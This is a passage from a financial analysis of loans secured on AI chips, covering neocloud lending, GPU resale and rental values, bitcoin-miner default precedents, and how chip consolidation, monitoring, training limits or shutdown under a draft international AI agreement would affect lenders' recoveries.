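Some chip makers and hyperscalers also own shares in the smaller companies that buy or rent out their chips. If one of those companies defaulted, they could lose their investment and a customer, and have to pay out on a guarantee. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that this kind of circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is for AI. The Fed thinks that large technology companies could end up absorbing losses from weaker borrowers, and that their balance sheets therefore understate their exposure.

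### One loan, several holders

The same loan can appear in several of these totals. Suppose a private credit fund made the $800 million example loan, and the neocloud fails after two payments, when it still owes $516 million. The fund then owes a bank $300 million on a credit line, and the other $216 million belongs to its investors, a pension fund and a life insurer. The fund has to repay the bank before returning anything to the investors.

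| Who bears the loss | Money at stake ($m) | Loss if the chips sell for $400m ($m) | Loss if the chips sell for $250m ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 300 | 0 | 50 |
| Pension fund and insurer | 216 | 116 | 216 |
| Total | 516 | 116 | 266 |

The fund would report a $516 million loan to an AI company. The bank would report $300 million of lending to private credit, and the pension fund and insurer would together report $216 million of investments in private credit. Someone who added up these reports would get $1,032 million, twice what the neocloud owes.

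A chip maker's guarantee would shift part of the loss to the chip maker. If Nvidia had promised that the chips would sell for at least $400 million and they sold for $250 million, Nvidia would pay the $150 million difference. The bank would then lose nothing, and the investors would lose $116 million.

The bank would usually be safer than the table suggests, because a fund makes many loans and could repay its credit line with income from its other loans. If only 5 percent of the fund's lending goes to AI companies, even a total loss on those loans is unlikely to cause the bank a loss. A fund that lends only for AI infrastructure would have much less other income to draw on after a consolidation rule.

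Data from members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, show about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, including money the funds haven't drawn. Estimates from commercial data run from $270 billion to $500 billion, according to The Asian Banker's *fsb flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market*. Insurance Journal reports that banks' total exposure is less than 0.5 percent of their assets.

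Those credit lines support private lending of every kind. AI companies account for 8 percent of private credit loans. If they also accounted for 8 percent of the borrowing these lines support, banks would have about $18 billion at stake through the lines on the FSB's figure, or $40 billion on the highest commercial estimate. These estimates are rough, because nobody has shown that banks finance AI loans and other private loans in the same proportion. They also exclude banks' direct loans to neoclouds and their SPVs.

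### Where the data stop

Regulators can't say with much confidence how much banks have lent to private credit funds, and they know less about what the funds did with the money. The FSB's official figure is less than half the highest commercial estimate. The lending is hard to track partly because one loan can involve a private equity firm, an insurer it owns and a credit fund, each under a different regulator and sometimes in a different country.

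Like Aldasoro and colleagues, Chicago Booth puts private credit for AI at about $200 billion, but the two estimates may not confirm each other. Chicago Booth's figure is for the financing of AI infrastructure, whereas theirs includes companies in other parts of the AI and cloud business. Chicago Booth also describes its figure as its own estimate of a market that is hard to observe.

Even figures for large public companies can conflict. EconoTimes reported that the seven companies in the Fed's count had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the middle of 2026. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, as expecting them to pass $800 billion before the end of the year. The two accounts differ by only a few months, and much of this debt may be unrelated to AI.

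Guarantees and other financing from chip makers are a bigger gap. Chicago Booth considers them among the least transparent parts of the market and doesn't estimate a total. A lender with a guarantee from Nvidia may know exactly what Nvidia has promised it, but it can't easily find out how many other lenders would rely on Nvidia in the same circumstances. Barr warned that such opacity can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides."

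Losses on private loans may also take a long time to show up, because the loans seldom trade and funds revalue them only from time to time. If a government ordered a neocloud to switch off its chips, the neocloud's lender would know within weeks that the rent had stopped, but a pension plan with money in the lender's fund might not see the full loss in its accounts for months.

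## What would a lender recover from repossessed chips?

Suppose the borrower in the example loan fails after two payments, owing $516 million. If its chips, originally worth $1,000 million, have lost 30 percent of their value each year, they are now worth $490 million, and selling them would repay 95 percent of the debt. If they have lost 40 percent a year, they are worth $360 million, and selling them would repay 70 percent. Legal costs and delays would reduce the recovery in both cases.

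Lenders have very little experience repossessing large AI clusters, so nobody can say with confidence which rate is more accurate. The evidence comes mostly from rental prices and from earlier loans secured on bitcoin-mining machines. In two well-documented defaults, the machines the lender took back were worth about 65 percent of the debt in one case and at most 74 percent in the other.

### Repossession and sale

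Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, covers loans secured on movable property. After a default, the lender can take the collateral without going to court if it does so peacefully. But servers sit in a guarded building that often belongs to someone else, so a chip lender needs either the building operator's cooperation or a court order. Lenders try to arrange access in advance. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan from March 2026 requires such arrangements, according to TheEnergyMag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi*. Article 9 also lets a lender disable equipment and sell it where it stands, which is much easier than removing thousands of servers.

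Every part of the sale has to be "commercially reasonable", including the timing, the advertising and the price. The lender must notify the borrower, any guarantor and certain other creditors, and ten days' notice is normally enough. The proceeds first cover the repossession and the sale, then the debt, and the borrower gets any surplus. If the proceeds fall short, the borrower still owes the rest. If the borrower agrees, the lender can instead keep the collateral and cancel the debt.

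A reasonable price is hard to establish when few used clusters are sold. Aircraft lenders have certified appraisers, standard maintenance logs and a resale market that dates to the 1970s. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, points out that GPU lenders have almost nothing comparable, apart from a few new rental price indexes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects AI data center debt to lead to lawsuits, including disputes over the value of depreciating GPUs.

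### What bankruptcy changes

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting debts or seizing property. The lender keeps its lien but can't repossess the chips without a judge's permission. The stay gives the borrower time to reorganize or find a buyer, and prevents any one creditor from breaking up a business that is worth more whole.

In the example, a lender secured on chips would lose about $80 million from a six-month wait, while a lender secured on land may lose little. The chips' value would fall from $490 million to $410 million at the 30 percent rate, or from $360 million to $279 million at the 40 percent rate.

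The lender can ask the judge to make the borrower compensate it for this decline, usually with monthly payments or a lien on other property. Payments covering $80 million over six months would be about $13 million a month, compared with ordinary loan payments of about $17 million. A borrower that couldn't afford its loan may not be able to afford these either. The lender can also ask the judge to lift the stay if the chips are worth less than the debt and the borrower doesn't need them to reorganize, but a neocloud can hardly reorganize without its chips. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 *Timbers* decision, the lender gets no interest for the wait if its collateral is worth less than the debt.

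Aircraft lenders are better protected than lenders on chips. When an airline goes bankrupt, US law lets the lender take back the plane after 60 days unless the airline has caught up on its payments and committed to making the rest. Congress has passed no such rule for chips.

An SPV normally stays outside its parent's bankruptcy, but the separation can fail. When the shopping mall owner General Growth Properties went bankrupt in 2009, it took dozens of its SPVs into bankruptcy too, including some that were paying their own debts, and the judge refused the lenders' requests to dismiss those cases. A parent's other creditors may also argue that the SPV was never really separate, to claim a share of its chips.

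### Selling the chips or running the cluster

A lender that gets control of the chips can sell them in separate lots. A server with eight H100s fits in many data centers, so it has many possible buyers. Nvidia's newer systems put 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack that draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the buyer needs a building designed for that power and cooling. Either buyer has to allow for the cost of removing, shipping and testing the chips, which earn nothing in the meantime, and for the risk that some are faulty.

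A lender can also leave the chips running where they are and collect the rent. A contractual right to do this is called a step-in right. In June 2025 Morgan Stanley began selling $5 billion of debt for xAI (Amodeo and Wagner, 2025, *Musk's xAI selling $5 billion in debt through Morgan Stanley*). McNulty writes that the contract lets the lenders take over Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs in Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until the lenders have recovered their money. The clause's exact terms are uncertain, because McNulty doesn't quote it and the Amodeo and Wagner report McNulty links to doesn't mention it.

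The lenders apparently never had to use it. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* reported that xAI and its sister company X would repay their debts in full. But SpaceX, xAI's new owner, soon did much what the lenders would have done and rented out the whole of Colossus 1. Anthropic took it for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Four months of that rent, before running costs, would have matched the $5 billion debt.

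A lender may not do as well as SpaceX, which found its tenant during a severe shortage of computing power and still had the staff who ran the site. A lender that steps in after a default may have to find both a tenant and staff. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and others also allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Several things besides the chips determine what a running cluster is worth:

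- *Power and the site.* The median US power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from its request for a grid connection to commercial operation, as Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, notes. A buyer might therefore pay a lot for chips that already have electricity. Feeley thinks that most of what lenders recover from failed neoclouds will come from powered sites. Unfortunately for chip lenders, their liens often don't cover the site.
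- *Networking.* SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of delays on the connections and mismatched chips. The mixture of chips made the cluster awkward for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*, so Anthropic took it for running finished models.
- *Staff.* During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures, which McNulty converts to about 9 percent a year. At that rate, the 32,000 or so H100s that the example loan could buy would have about eight failures a day. Some faulty chips produce wrong answers without crashing. The operations team knows which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and McNulty argues that nobody has written most of this down.

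A lender would therefore want to keep paying the staff and the electricity company from the first day. If the staff leave or the company cuts off the power, the lender will probably end up selling only the servers.

### What chips have rented for

Good records of resale prices don't exist, so most of the evidence on value comes from rents. The spot rent for an H100 fell by about 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or about 34 percent a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Feeley cites. If the chips in the example lost value at the same rate, they would be worth $430 million after two years, and the lender would recover 83 percent of the debt. Resale prices could fall faster than rents, because an older chip has fewer years left to earn rent.

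H100 rents then rose 40 percent by spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which attributes the rise to surging demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised money. Rents for newer chips rose more. Tunguz (2026) reported that the rent for Nvidia's B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Over the same weeks, its premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200's rent also rose, from $2.03 to $3.15.

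In late November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, an H200 for $6.88, a B200 for $9.52 and a B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, yet it cost more than twice as much to rent. Two lenders with similar chips as collateral could therefore recover very different amounts.

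The market showed signs of weakness in the same month. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh also reports that Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. JPMorgan expects chip makers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

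Measures of H100 rental prices don't agree very well. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction price of $2.74 an hour with a median advertised price of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains that its index combines cloud price lists, marketplaces and surveys of contract prices, so the result depends on how SemiAnalysis weights them. A lender trying to sell 32,000 chips at once would probably get less than any of these prices suggest.

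### Three years or six?

CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, while Nebius moved from four years to five in January 2026. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused big technology companies of overstating their profits by assuming similarly long lives, despite Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years. If the chips in the example lost all their value in equal yearly amounts over three years, they would be worth $333 million after two years, enough to repay 65 percent of the debt. Over six years, they would be worth $667 million after two years, $151 million more than the debt.

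The case for a long useful life is that a chip no longer good enough for training the best models can still run smaller ones. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and SemiAnalysis still publishes a rental index for it. The cloud company Spheron's price guide, *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), listed new H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000 each in July 2026, when the model was about four years old. The price per chip in 2025 had been about $31,000. But the 2026 figures were asking prices for new cards, and buyers would expect a discount on used ones.

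Chips may have short economic lives because a chip that still works can be a poor use of electricity. If power is scarce, the owner of a site may do better by replacing old chips with new ones that get more done per kilowatt. This was hard to see during the 2026 shortage, when customers would rent almost any chip. Shorter lives would hurt neoclouds badly. CFi.CN's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, summarizes broker research that found neocloud projects fail to earn their cost of capital if the chips last less than five years.

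Both sides could be right about the chips. A chip that loses 40 percent of its value every year may run for six years, but by then it is worth less than 5 percent of its purchase price. The lender could lose money if the chips lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan.

| End of year | Debt ($m) | Chips, losing 30% a year ($m) | Chips, losing 40% a year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 664 | 700 | 600 |
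| 2 | 516 | 490 | 360 |
| 3 | 357 | 343 | 216 |
| 4 | 186 | 240 | 130 |

At the end of year two, the lender breaks even if the chips have lost about 28 percent of their value a year. Investors have forecast losses both above and below that rate. Valor is an investment firm that raised money to buy chips and lease them to xAI. In its base case, Valor assumed the chips would sell for a quarter of their purchase price after five years, according to LongPort's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips*. That is a loss of about 24 percent a year, which would leave the example lender fully covered. In its pessimistic case, Valor assumed the chips would go to refiners for their gold and copper.

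Valor was pitching to shareholders, who had reason to care what the chips would be worth after five years. *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* (Wirz, 2025) reported that in a similar 2025 xAI deal, rent would pay off the debt within five years, and the shareholders' return would depend largely on what the chips were worth afterwards.

A step-in right would let the lender in the example take over the chips and rent them out, but this probably wouldn't rescue the lender if the chips' price had fallen to $360 million. Rents would probably have collapsed too, since nobody would sell chips for $360 million if they could earn $459 million a year after costs. That figure assumes the lender rents out 32,000 H100s 70 percent of the time at $2.95 an hour each, collecting about $579 million a year and paying $120 million in running costs. At that rent, it would recover its $516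 million with interest in about 14 months. At half that rent, it would need about three and a half years.

### China's 2021 mining ban

A bitcoin-mining machine is a computer that can do only one kind of calculation, which it repeats trillions of times a second to compete for new bitcoins. Its income depends on the price of bitcoin and the number of competing machines.

In May 2021 China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Provinces ordered mines to shut over the following weeks, and in September the government banned mining nationwide. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining power dropped from 46 percent in April to almost nothing in July. Worldwide mining power fell by about half. Owners sold machines cheaply or shipped them abroad, mostly to the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia, where many had to wait for a site with electricity.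 Other owners kept mining in secret, and by early 2022 China again had about a fifth of the world's mining power.

Mining machines outside China earned more after the ban because they had less competition. World mining power had recovered by December. This is the closest precedent for a government order that forces owners to move computing hardware. The machines kept much of their value because owners could run them elsewhere.

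The ban didn't cause the loan defaults that came a year later. It may have encouraged the lending by making American mines more profitable.

### The defaults of 2022

NYDIG, a New York financial firm, lent about $378 million against bitcoin-mining machines between October 2020 and May 2022, according to data cited by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The price of bitcoin fell from nearly $69,000 in November 2021 to below $20,000 the following June. Miners kept switching on machines they had already ordered, so each machine earned a smaller share of a less valuable currency. The machines' resale prices fell for the same reasons.

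Stronghold Digital Mining, in Pennsylvania, had borrowed $67.4 million for 26,200 machines. By June 2022 it was running only about a third of its machines. The parent hadn't guaranteed the loan, and Fortune (2022) reported that the same machines were now available for less than $50 million. In August Stronghold agreed to hand over the machines, and its lender, NYDIG, cancelled the whole debt. Stronghold delivered them in seven batches over about ten weeks, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miner Stronghold Digital Completes Debt Restructuring* (2022).

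Iris Energy, an Australian bitcoin miner, had put its machines in special-purpose vehicles (SPVs). In November, Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miner Iris Flags Risk of Default on $103 Million of Debt* (2022) reported that the parent would no longer support the SPVs unless the lender agreed to refinance. Two of the SPVs were making about $2 million a month and owed $7 million a month, a coverage ratio of 0.29. DatacenterDynamics reported that after the default, Iris's other subsidiaries ended the hosting agreements and the machines stopped running. The lender had a claim on idle machines that Iris valued at well below the debt. Iris kept about 90 megawatts of power capacity for other uses, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miner Iris Energy unplugs hardware collateralizing over $100 million in loans*.

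Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. About two months later, the judge let it give NYDIG roughly 27,400 machines, worth about $25 million, to settle a $38.6 million loan. The bankruptcy stay delayed NYDIG only briefly, probably because Core Scientific no longer wanted the machines.

| Borrower | Debt ($m) | Value of the machines ($m) | Share of debt covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronghold | 67.4 | Under 50 | Under 74% |
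| Iris Energy | Over 107 | "Well below" the debt | — |
| Core Scientific | 38.6 | About 25 | About 65% |

Together, the three borrowers owed more than half the amount NYDIG had lent to all miners. They failed within a few months of one another because they all depended on the same price. In the example loan, recoveries of 65 to 74 percent would bring in $335 million to $382 million, close to what the lender would recover if chips lost 40 percent of their value a year.

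NYDIG may have recovered more than the table suggests, because it put many of the machines back into operation and the price of bitcoin later rose. NYDIG also took machines from another borrower, Greenidge, in January 2023 and paid Greenidge to run them. Greenidge still owed $21 million, so it agreed to give NYDIG a 44-megawatt mining site, according to TheEnergyMag's *Greenidge Sells 44MW Bitcoin Mining Site to NYDIG, Settles $21M Debt* (2023). This supports Feeley's view that the site can be worth more to a lender than aging hardware.

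### How AI chips differ from mining machines

Bitcoin miners had no customers under contract, so a fall in the price of bitcoin hurt their lenders almost at once. A take-or-pay contract protects a chip lender from a fall in rents, as long as the customer can pay. TheEnergyMag also finds that lenders have much tighter control now, and the lenders behind CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan are confident enough to advance 90 percent of the equipment's cost. At that ratio, the borrower in the example would owe $581 million after two payments, and chips worth $490 million would cover only 84 percent of that debt.

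AI chips can also do many kinds of work, so a fall in demand from one industry needn't make them worthless. But they are harder to move than mining machines, because large AI clusters need fast networks, specialized cooling and skilled staff. A mining machine needs little more than electricity, an internet connection and cool air, and works as well alone as in a group of ten thousand.

Companies have disclosed roughly $62 billion of chip-backed loans, about 160 times what NYDIG lent to miners. NYDIG struggled to find places to run tens of thousands of machines. If several neoclouds failed together, their lenders might be trying to sell or rehouse hundreds of thousands of chips, and few buyers have that much spare power.

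In 2021 a Chinese miner could ship its machines to Texas, and a lender could have done the same with repossessed ones. But the 2025 draft agreement would require inspectors' approval before most chips could be moved.

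## What would each form of consolidation do to a loan?

Suppose a consolidation rule takes effect when the example loan is two years old. The borrower owes $516 million and has to pay about $200 million over the next year. Its customer pays $400 million a year, which leaves $280 million after operating costs. If inspectors only monitor the chips where they are, the borrower can probably keep paying on time. If a government destroys the chips or switches them off permanently, and pays no compensation, the lender could lose the whole $516 million.

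The table lists the measures from mildest to harshest. The figures are calculated for an invented loan, since no government has tried any of these measures with AI chips. The example loan is fully drawn by this point, so the column on further draws applies to a similar borrower that is still buying equipment.

| Measure | Income over the next year ($m) | Lien | Further draws | Shortfall or loss ($m) |
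|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in place | About 280 | Intact, but the chips are harder to sell | Possible if the lenders agree | None |
| Relocation, with six idle months | 140 | Intact, but may need new paperwork | Blocked until the servers are in place | 60 that year |
| Limits on permitted work, with income down 40% | 168 | Intact, on chips that earn less | Blocked after a default | 32 a year |
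| Permanent switch-off, no resale or compensation | 0 | On chips nobody can use | Blocked | 516 |
| Purchase by the state | 0 | Moves to the purchase money | Blocked | 26 to 156 |
| Destruction, no compensation | 0 | Nothing left to claim | Blocked | 516 |

### Monitoring in place

Under monitoring alone, the chips stay where they are and the customer keeps paying. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, but fewer visits once tamper-resistant controls on the chips can do some of the monitoring.

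The borrower's main problem would be interruptions. If inspectors shut the cluster for a week to install their equipment, and the customer doesn't pay for that week, the borrower loses about $8 million. That is far too little to make it miss a payment, but its coverage over three months drops from 1.40 to about 1.25, below the 1.35 minimum in CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0. The borrower's parent would have to put in about $5 million to fix the breach.

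A lasting rise in costs would be harder to deal with. If monitoring cost the borrower more than about $10 million a year, or roughly $300 a chip, coverage would be below 1.35 every month. CoreWeave can't use its own money to cure a breach every month indefinitely, so it would have to ask the lenders to relax the covenant. The lenders would probably agree, since the borrower could still easily make its payments.

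Delays in replacing failed chips would reduce a cluster's capacity only slightly. A cluster of 32,000 H100s might have about eight failures a day. If every replacement had to wait out the draft agreement's 14-day notice period, about 110 chips, or a third of one percent, would be out of service at any time.

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, which might make customers such as AI developers want to leave. But every large cluster in the participating countries would have inspectors, so these customers would have nowhere better to go.

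Monitoring could still interfere with new borrowing. Each time the SPV draws money under CoreWeave's agreement, it has to confirm, among other things, that the lenders need no government approval to enforce their rights against the collateral, apart from approvals already obtained or too minor to matter. This might stop being true once moving the chips required the Technical Body's permission. Lenders holding more than half of the loan could waive the requirement, though they might ask for something in return.

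### Selling chips that need permission to move

The transfer rules in the draft agreement would apply under even the mildest form of monitoring. They wouldn't affect a borrower that keeps paying, but they would reduce what the lender could recover from one that stops.

The 14 days' notice is a small part of this. If the chips lose 30 or 40 percent of their value a year, a two-week delay costs the lender about $7 million. The lender usually has to give the borrower about ten days' notice of a sale anyway, and the two notice periods could run at the same time.

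The loss of buyers would cost the lender more. A buyer would need space in a declared facility, and the presumption of denial would rule out most buyers in countries outside the agreement. Suppose the smaller pool of bidders lowers the price by a fifth. Chips that would have sold for $490 million would sell for $392 million, and the lender's loss would rise from $26 million to $124 million. If they would have sold for $360 million, they would sell for $288 million, and the loss would rise from $156 million to $228 million. The size of the discount is a guess, but even a fairly small discount can add a lot to the loss because the lender had so little margin.

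Selling the chips for parts wouldn't be an easy way out either, because of the draft's limits on salvage.

A lender could avoid much of this by taking over the SPV and leaving the chips where they are. The DDTL 5.0 lenders could do this through their pledge over the SPV's ownership. It's unclear whether a change of owner would count as a transfer under the draft, but inspectors would have less reason to object if the chips stayed in place. Transfer controls would therefore make the pledge more useful relative to the lien on the chips.

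### Forced relocation

The draft agreement would mostly relocate clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, or less than about $31 million of chips at 2025 prices. The 32,000 chips securing the example loan would stay where they are if they were all at one site. A borrower with the same chips spread over dozens of small sites might have to move all of them. A borrower might also have to move all of them if its country withdrew from the agreement and chose to send its clusters abroad.

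If the move keeps the chips idle for six months, the borrower earns $140 million that year and owes $200 million, so coverage is 0.70. This optimistically assumes operating costs stop while the chips are off. If the borrower keeps paying for staff, insurance and the old building, it could have only $80 million left for the lender.

The borrower would run out of cash well before the end of the move. Under CoreWeave's formula, the borrower's reserve at this stage would be about $24 million. Debt payments are about $17 million a month, so the reserve would last around six weeks. Over the full six months, the parent would have to provide another $76 million. It might recover some of this when the chips started earning again.

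A quicker move would do much less harm. If operating costs stop, the borrower can lose about 104 days of income in a year and still earn the $200 million it owes. Losing the full 120 days the draft allows for consolidation would leave it $12 million short, which the reserve could cover. Sitting idle for six months would leave it $60 million short.

The covenants in DDTL 5.0 don't directly forbid the SPV from moving its servers to another building, although the loan's separate collateral agreement may. But if a data center lease ends early, the SPV is in default. A government order to leave a building could therefore put the loan in default even if the SPV had enough cash to keep paying.

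The lien would normally follow the chips to a new site in the same country. The lenders would also want the new landlord's written permission to enter the building and remove their collateral. The SPV has 120 days after signing a new lease to try to get this permission.

Moving chips abroad would be harder because each country has its own rules on liens. CoreWeave's lenders signed separate security agreements for its Canadian subsidiaries, under Canadian law. If a government sent the chips to a country where the lenders had no valid lien, losing the lien would itself be a default.

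A borrower still drawing on a loan like DDTL 5.0 could not borrow more until the servers had reached the new site and the power was on.

### Limits on permitted work

The draft agreement would let owners run existing models but ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A cluster of 32,000 H100s, working at half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, would finish the largest legal training run in less than nine hours. The borrower would need about a thousand such runs to keep the chips busy for a year, and each would need advance approval. In practice, the borrower would have to earn nearly all its rent from running models or from other kinds of computing.

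The limit would also stop companies from training models that were already behind the leaders in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

Suppose the ban cuts the borrower's income after costs by 40 percent. The borrower then earns $168 million against the $200 million due, which is a coverage ratio of 0.84 and a shortfall of $32 million. If operating costs are fixed at $120 million, a 28 percent drop in customers' payments is enough to cut income by that much.

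The lender would still be much better off than under a shutdown. At $168 million a year, the borrower could repay the $516 million with interest in about 3.7 years instead of three, so a lender willing to wait another eight months could get all its money back. But by then the chips would be more than five and a half years old, near the end of the six-year life that CoreWeave assumes, and might no longer bring in revenue.

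A take-or-pay customer would normally still owe its rent after the ban, and it could use the chips to run models instead of training them. But it might argue in court that the new law had defeated the purpose of the contract. The outcome would depend on contract wording that CoreWeave has mostly kept confidential.

If the customer ended or suspended the whole contract, DDTL 5.0's clause on lost contracts would apply. If the customer gave up only 40 percent of its capacity, the clause might not apply, but the SPV would fail the coverage test at the end of the first month, with a ratio of about 1.2.

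The SPV would also need the lenders' consent to rent the spare chips to a new customer, because its agreement generally limits it to serving the two customers whose contracts back the loan. The lenders would have little reason to refuse a customer that could pay.

The Technical Body could also make the chips poorly suited to training by slowing them or the connections between them. If this also made the chips slower at running models, it would be worse for lenders than a ban on training alone, because customers pay for computing speed.

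### Switching off

While the chips are off, the rent stops, but interest keeps accruing and the chips keep aging. After a year at the ordinary interest rate of 8 percent, the borrower would owe $558 million.

| | If chips lose 30% a year ($m) | If chips lose 40% a year ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the lender sells at the end of year two | 26 | 156 |
| Loss if the chips are off for a year and the lender then sells | 215 | 342 |

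The wait costs the lender nearly $190 million in both cases. That figure excludes storage and security costs, and it assumes that somebody will want to buy the chips afterwards.

A halt would probably last much longer than a year. Scher and colleagues want one to continue until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The example loan has three years left and the chips may have four, so for the lender even a five-year halt would have the same effect as a permanent one.

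If the chips can never run again, nobody is allowed to buy them and no government pays for them, the lender loses the $516 million, less any cash left in the SPV. The lien would still be valid, but it might not be worth enforcing, because whoever owned the chips would have to house them, guard them and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Several clauses in DDTL 5.0 would do little to help the lenders here. One covers equipment "rendered unfit for its intended use for any reason whatsoever", which is probably broad enough to include chips that nobody may legally use. But it requires the SPV to repay part of the loan only if the SPV receives insurance money or compensation for that equipment.

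The illegality clause applies if a new law makes it unlawful for a lender to provide or keep a loan, but it doesn't cover a law against using the chips. Another clause makes the borrower compensate lenders if a new law raises the loan's cost to them, and the agreement explicitly counts treaties as laws. If regulators responded to a shutdown by making banks hold more capital against chip-backed loans, the borrower could owe its lenders more just as its income stopped.

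The SPV also promises its lenders that it will obey the law, so it couldn't protect its income by ignoring the order. A violation serious enough to harm the business would also breach the loan.

### Purchase by the state

A government purchase could repay the lender in full if the price were at least about 52 percent of what the chips originally cost. Two-year-old chips that had lost 30 percent of their value each year would be worth $490 million, which would leave the lender $26 million short. If they had lost 40 percent a year, they would be worth $360 million, and the lender would be $156 million short. A government could therefore pay what looked like a fair market price and still leave the lender with a loss.

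The lender might not receive the whole price. Under DDTL 5.0, the SPV can first deduct taxes and the cost of obtaining the payment. It may also have to share the money with the banks that sold it interest-rate hedges. If interest rates have fallen, the SPV could owe those banks money when it cancels the hedges.

Delay would add to the loss. The SPV has five business days to pass on compensation, but that period starts only when the money arrives. Until then, interest on $516 million builds up at about $3.4 million a month, and the SPV has no rent to pay it with.

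A government that bought only some of the chips could cause a default even at a fair price. Suppose it takes half of them for $245 million, and the borrower's income falls by half to $140 million. The debt drops to $271 million. Repaying that over the three remaining years would cost about $105 million a year. The borrower could afford this, although its coverage of 1.33 would be just below the 1.35 minimum. But under DDTL 5.0, compensation cancels the last scheduled repayments first. The next year's principal stays at $159 million, and interest brings the total due to about $181 million, so coverage falls to 0.77. To prevent a default, the lenders would have to spread the payments out again and relax the coverage test slightly.

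The terms differ for a voluntary sale. DDTL 5.0 bars the SPV from selling its GPU servers to outsiders, and doing so is a default with no grace period. A government buying chips by agreement would need to persuade the lenders as well as the owner, or pay enough to clear the loan. If it bought the SPV instead, the SPV would have to repay the loan in full because its ownership had changed.

### Destruction

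The 2025 draft does not call for destroying working chips in countries that stay in the agreement. Scher and colleagues recognize that a country that kept its chips could break the agreement and restart quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the chips and the factories that make them had been dismantled. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips as a compromise between safety and cost, and they rely on inspections to make this safe enough. A government that lost faith in the inspections might reconsider keeping the chips.

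Without compensation, destroying the chips costs the lender $516 million, the same as switching them off permanently, but it also removes any chance that the government will later let them run again. That chance has value if the halt might be short. If the chips were allowed to run again after two years, they might be worth $240 million at the 30 percent rate or $130 million at the 40 percent rate. The debt would have grown to about $602 million by then, so the lender could recover between 22 and 40 percent of it.

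The site would survive the destruction of the chips, but chip lenders often have no lien on it. Destroying chips in one country could also make chips elsewhere more valuable, as China's ban did for bitcoin-mining machines in other countries, and that would benefit other lenders.

### The training ban compared with gathering the chips

Under the draft agreement, the ban on large training runs may hurt lenders more than gathering the chips would. Large clusters could mostly stay where they are, so gathering would cost the example borrower little. If the ban cut the borrower's income by 40 percent, the borrower would be $32 million short every year, or $96 million over the rest of the loan. Even a six-month move would leave it only $60 million short if its operating costs stopped.

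The 40 percent figure is invented. The borrower can make its loan payments as long as its income after costs falls by no more than about 28 percent. If operating costs are fixed, that equals a fifth of the rent its customers pay. A ban would therefore leave the borrower unable to cover the payments from its income if it removed more than a fifth of the rent, after allowing for any new customers.

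A ban could put some loans at risk. One loan, DDTL 3.0, pays for equipment that CoreWeave uses to serve its long-term contract with OpenAI. OpenAI could still sell access to its existing models after a ban, but it might find it harder to raise money from investors who had expected better models. If OpenAI pays about a year after being billed, as the loan's terms suggest, it could owe a lot of rent when the ban took effect.

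The customers behind DDTL 5.5 are more varied. CoreWeave (2026) describes them as leading AI, financial services and technology companies. A bank that rents chips to analyze its own data probably doesn't care much about a limit on training frontier models. But the loan lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract. If rents fell after a ban, CoreWeave would have to renew those contracts at the lower rents while still repaying the debt.

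Rents might fall a long way, because chips that had been used for training would compete for other work. If training accounts for 40 percent of all spending on rented chips, and the remaining customers spend no more than before, average rents would fall by 40 percent. Once its contract had expired, a borrower like the one in the example would collect $240 million a year and have $120 million left after costs, which would give a coverage of 0.60.

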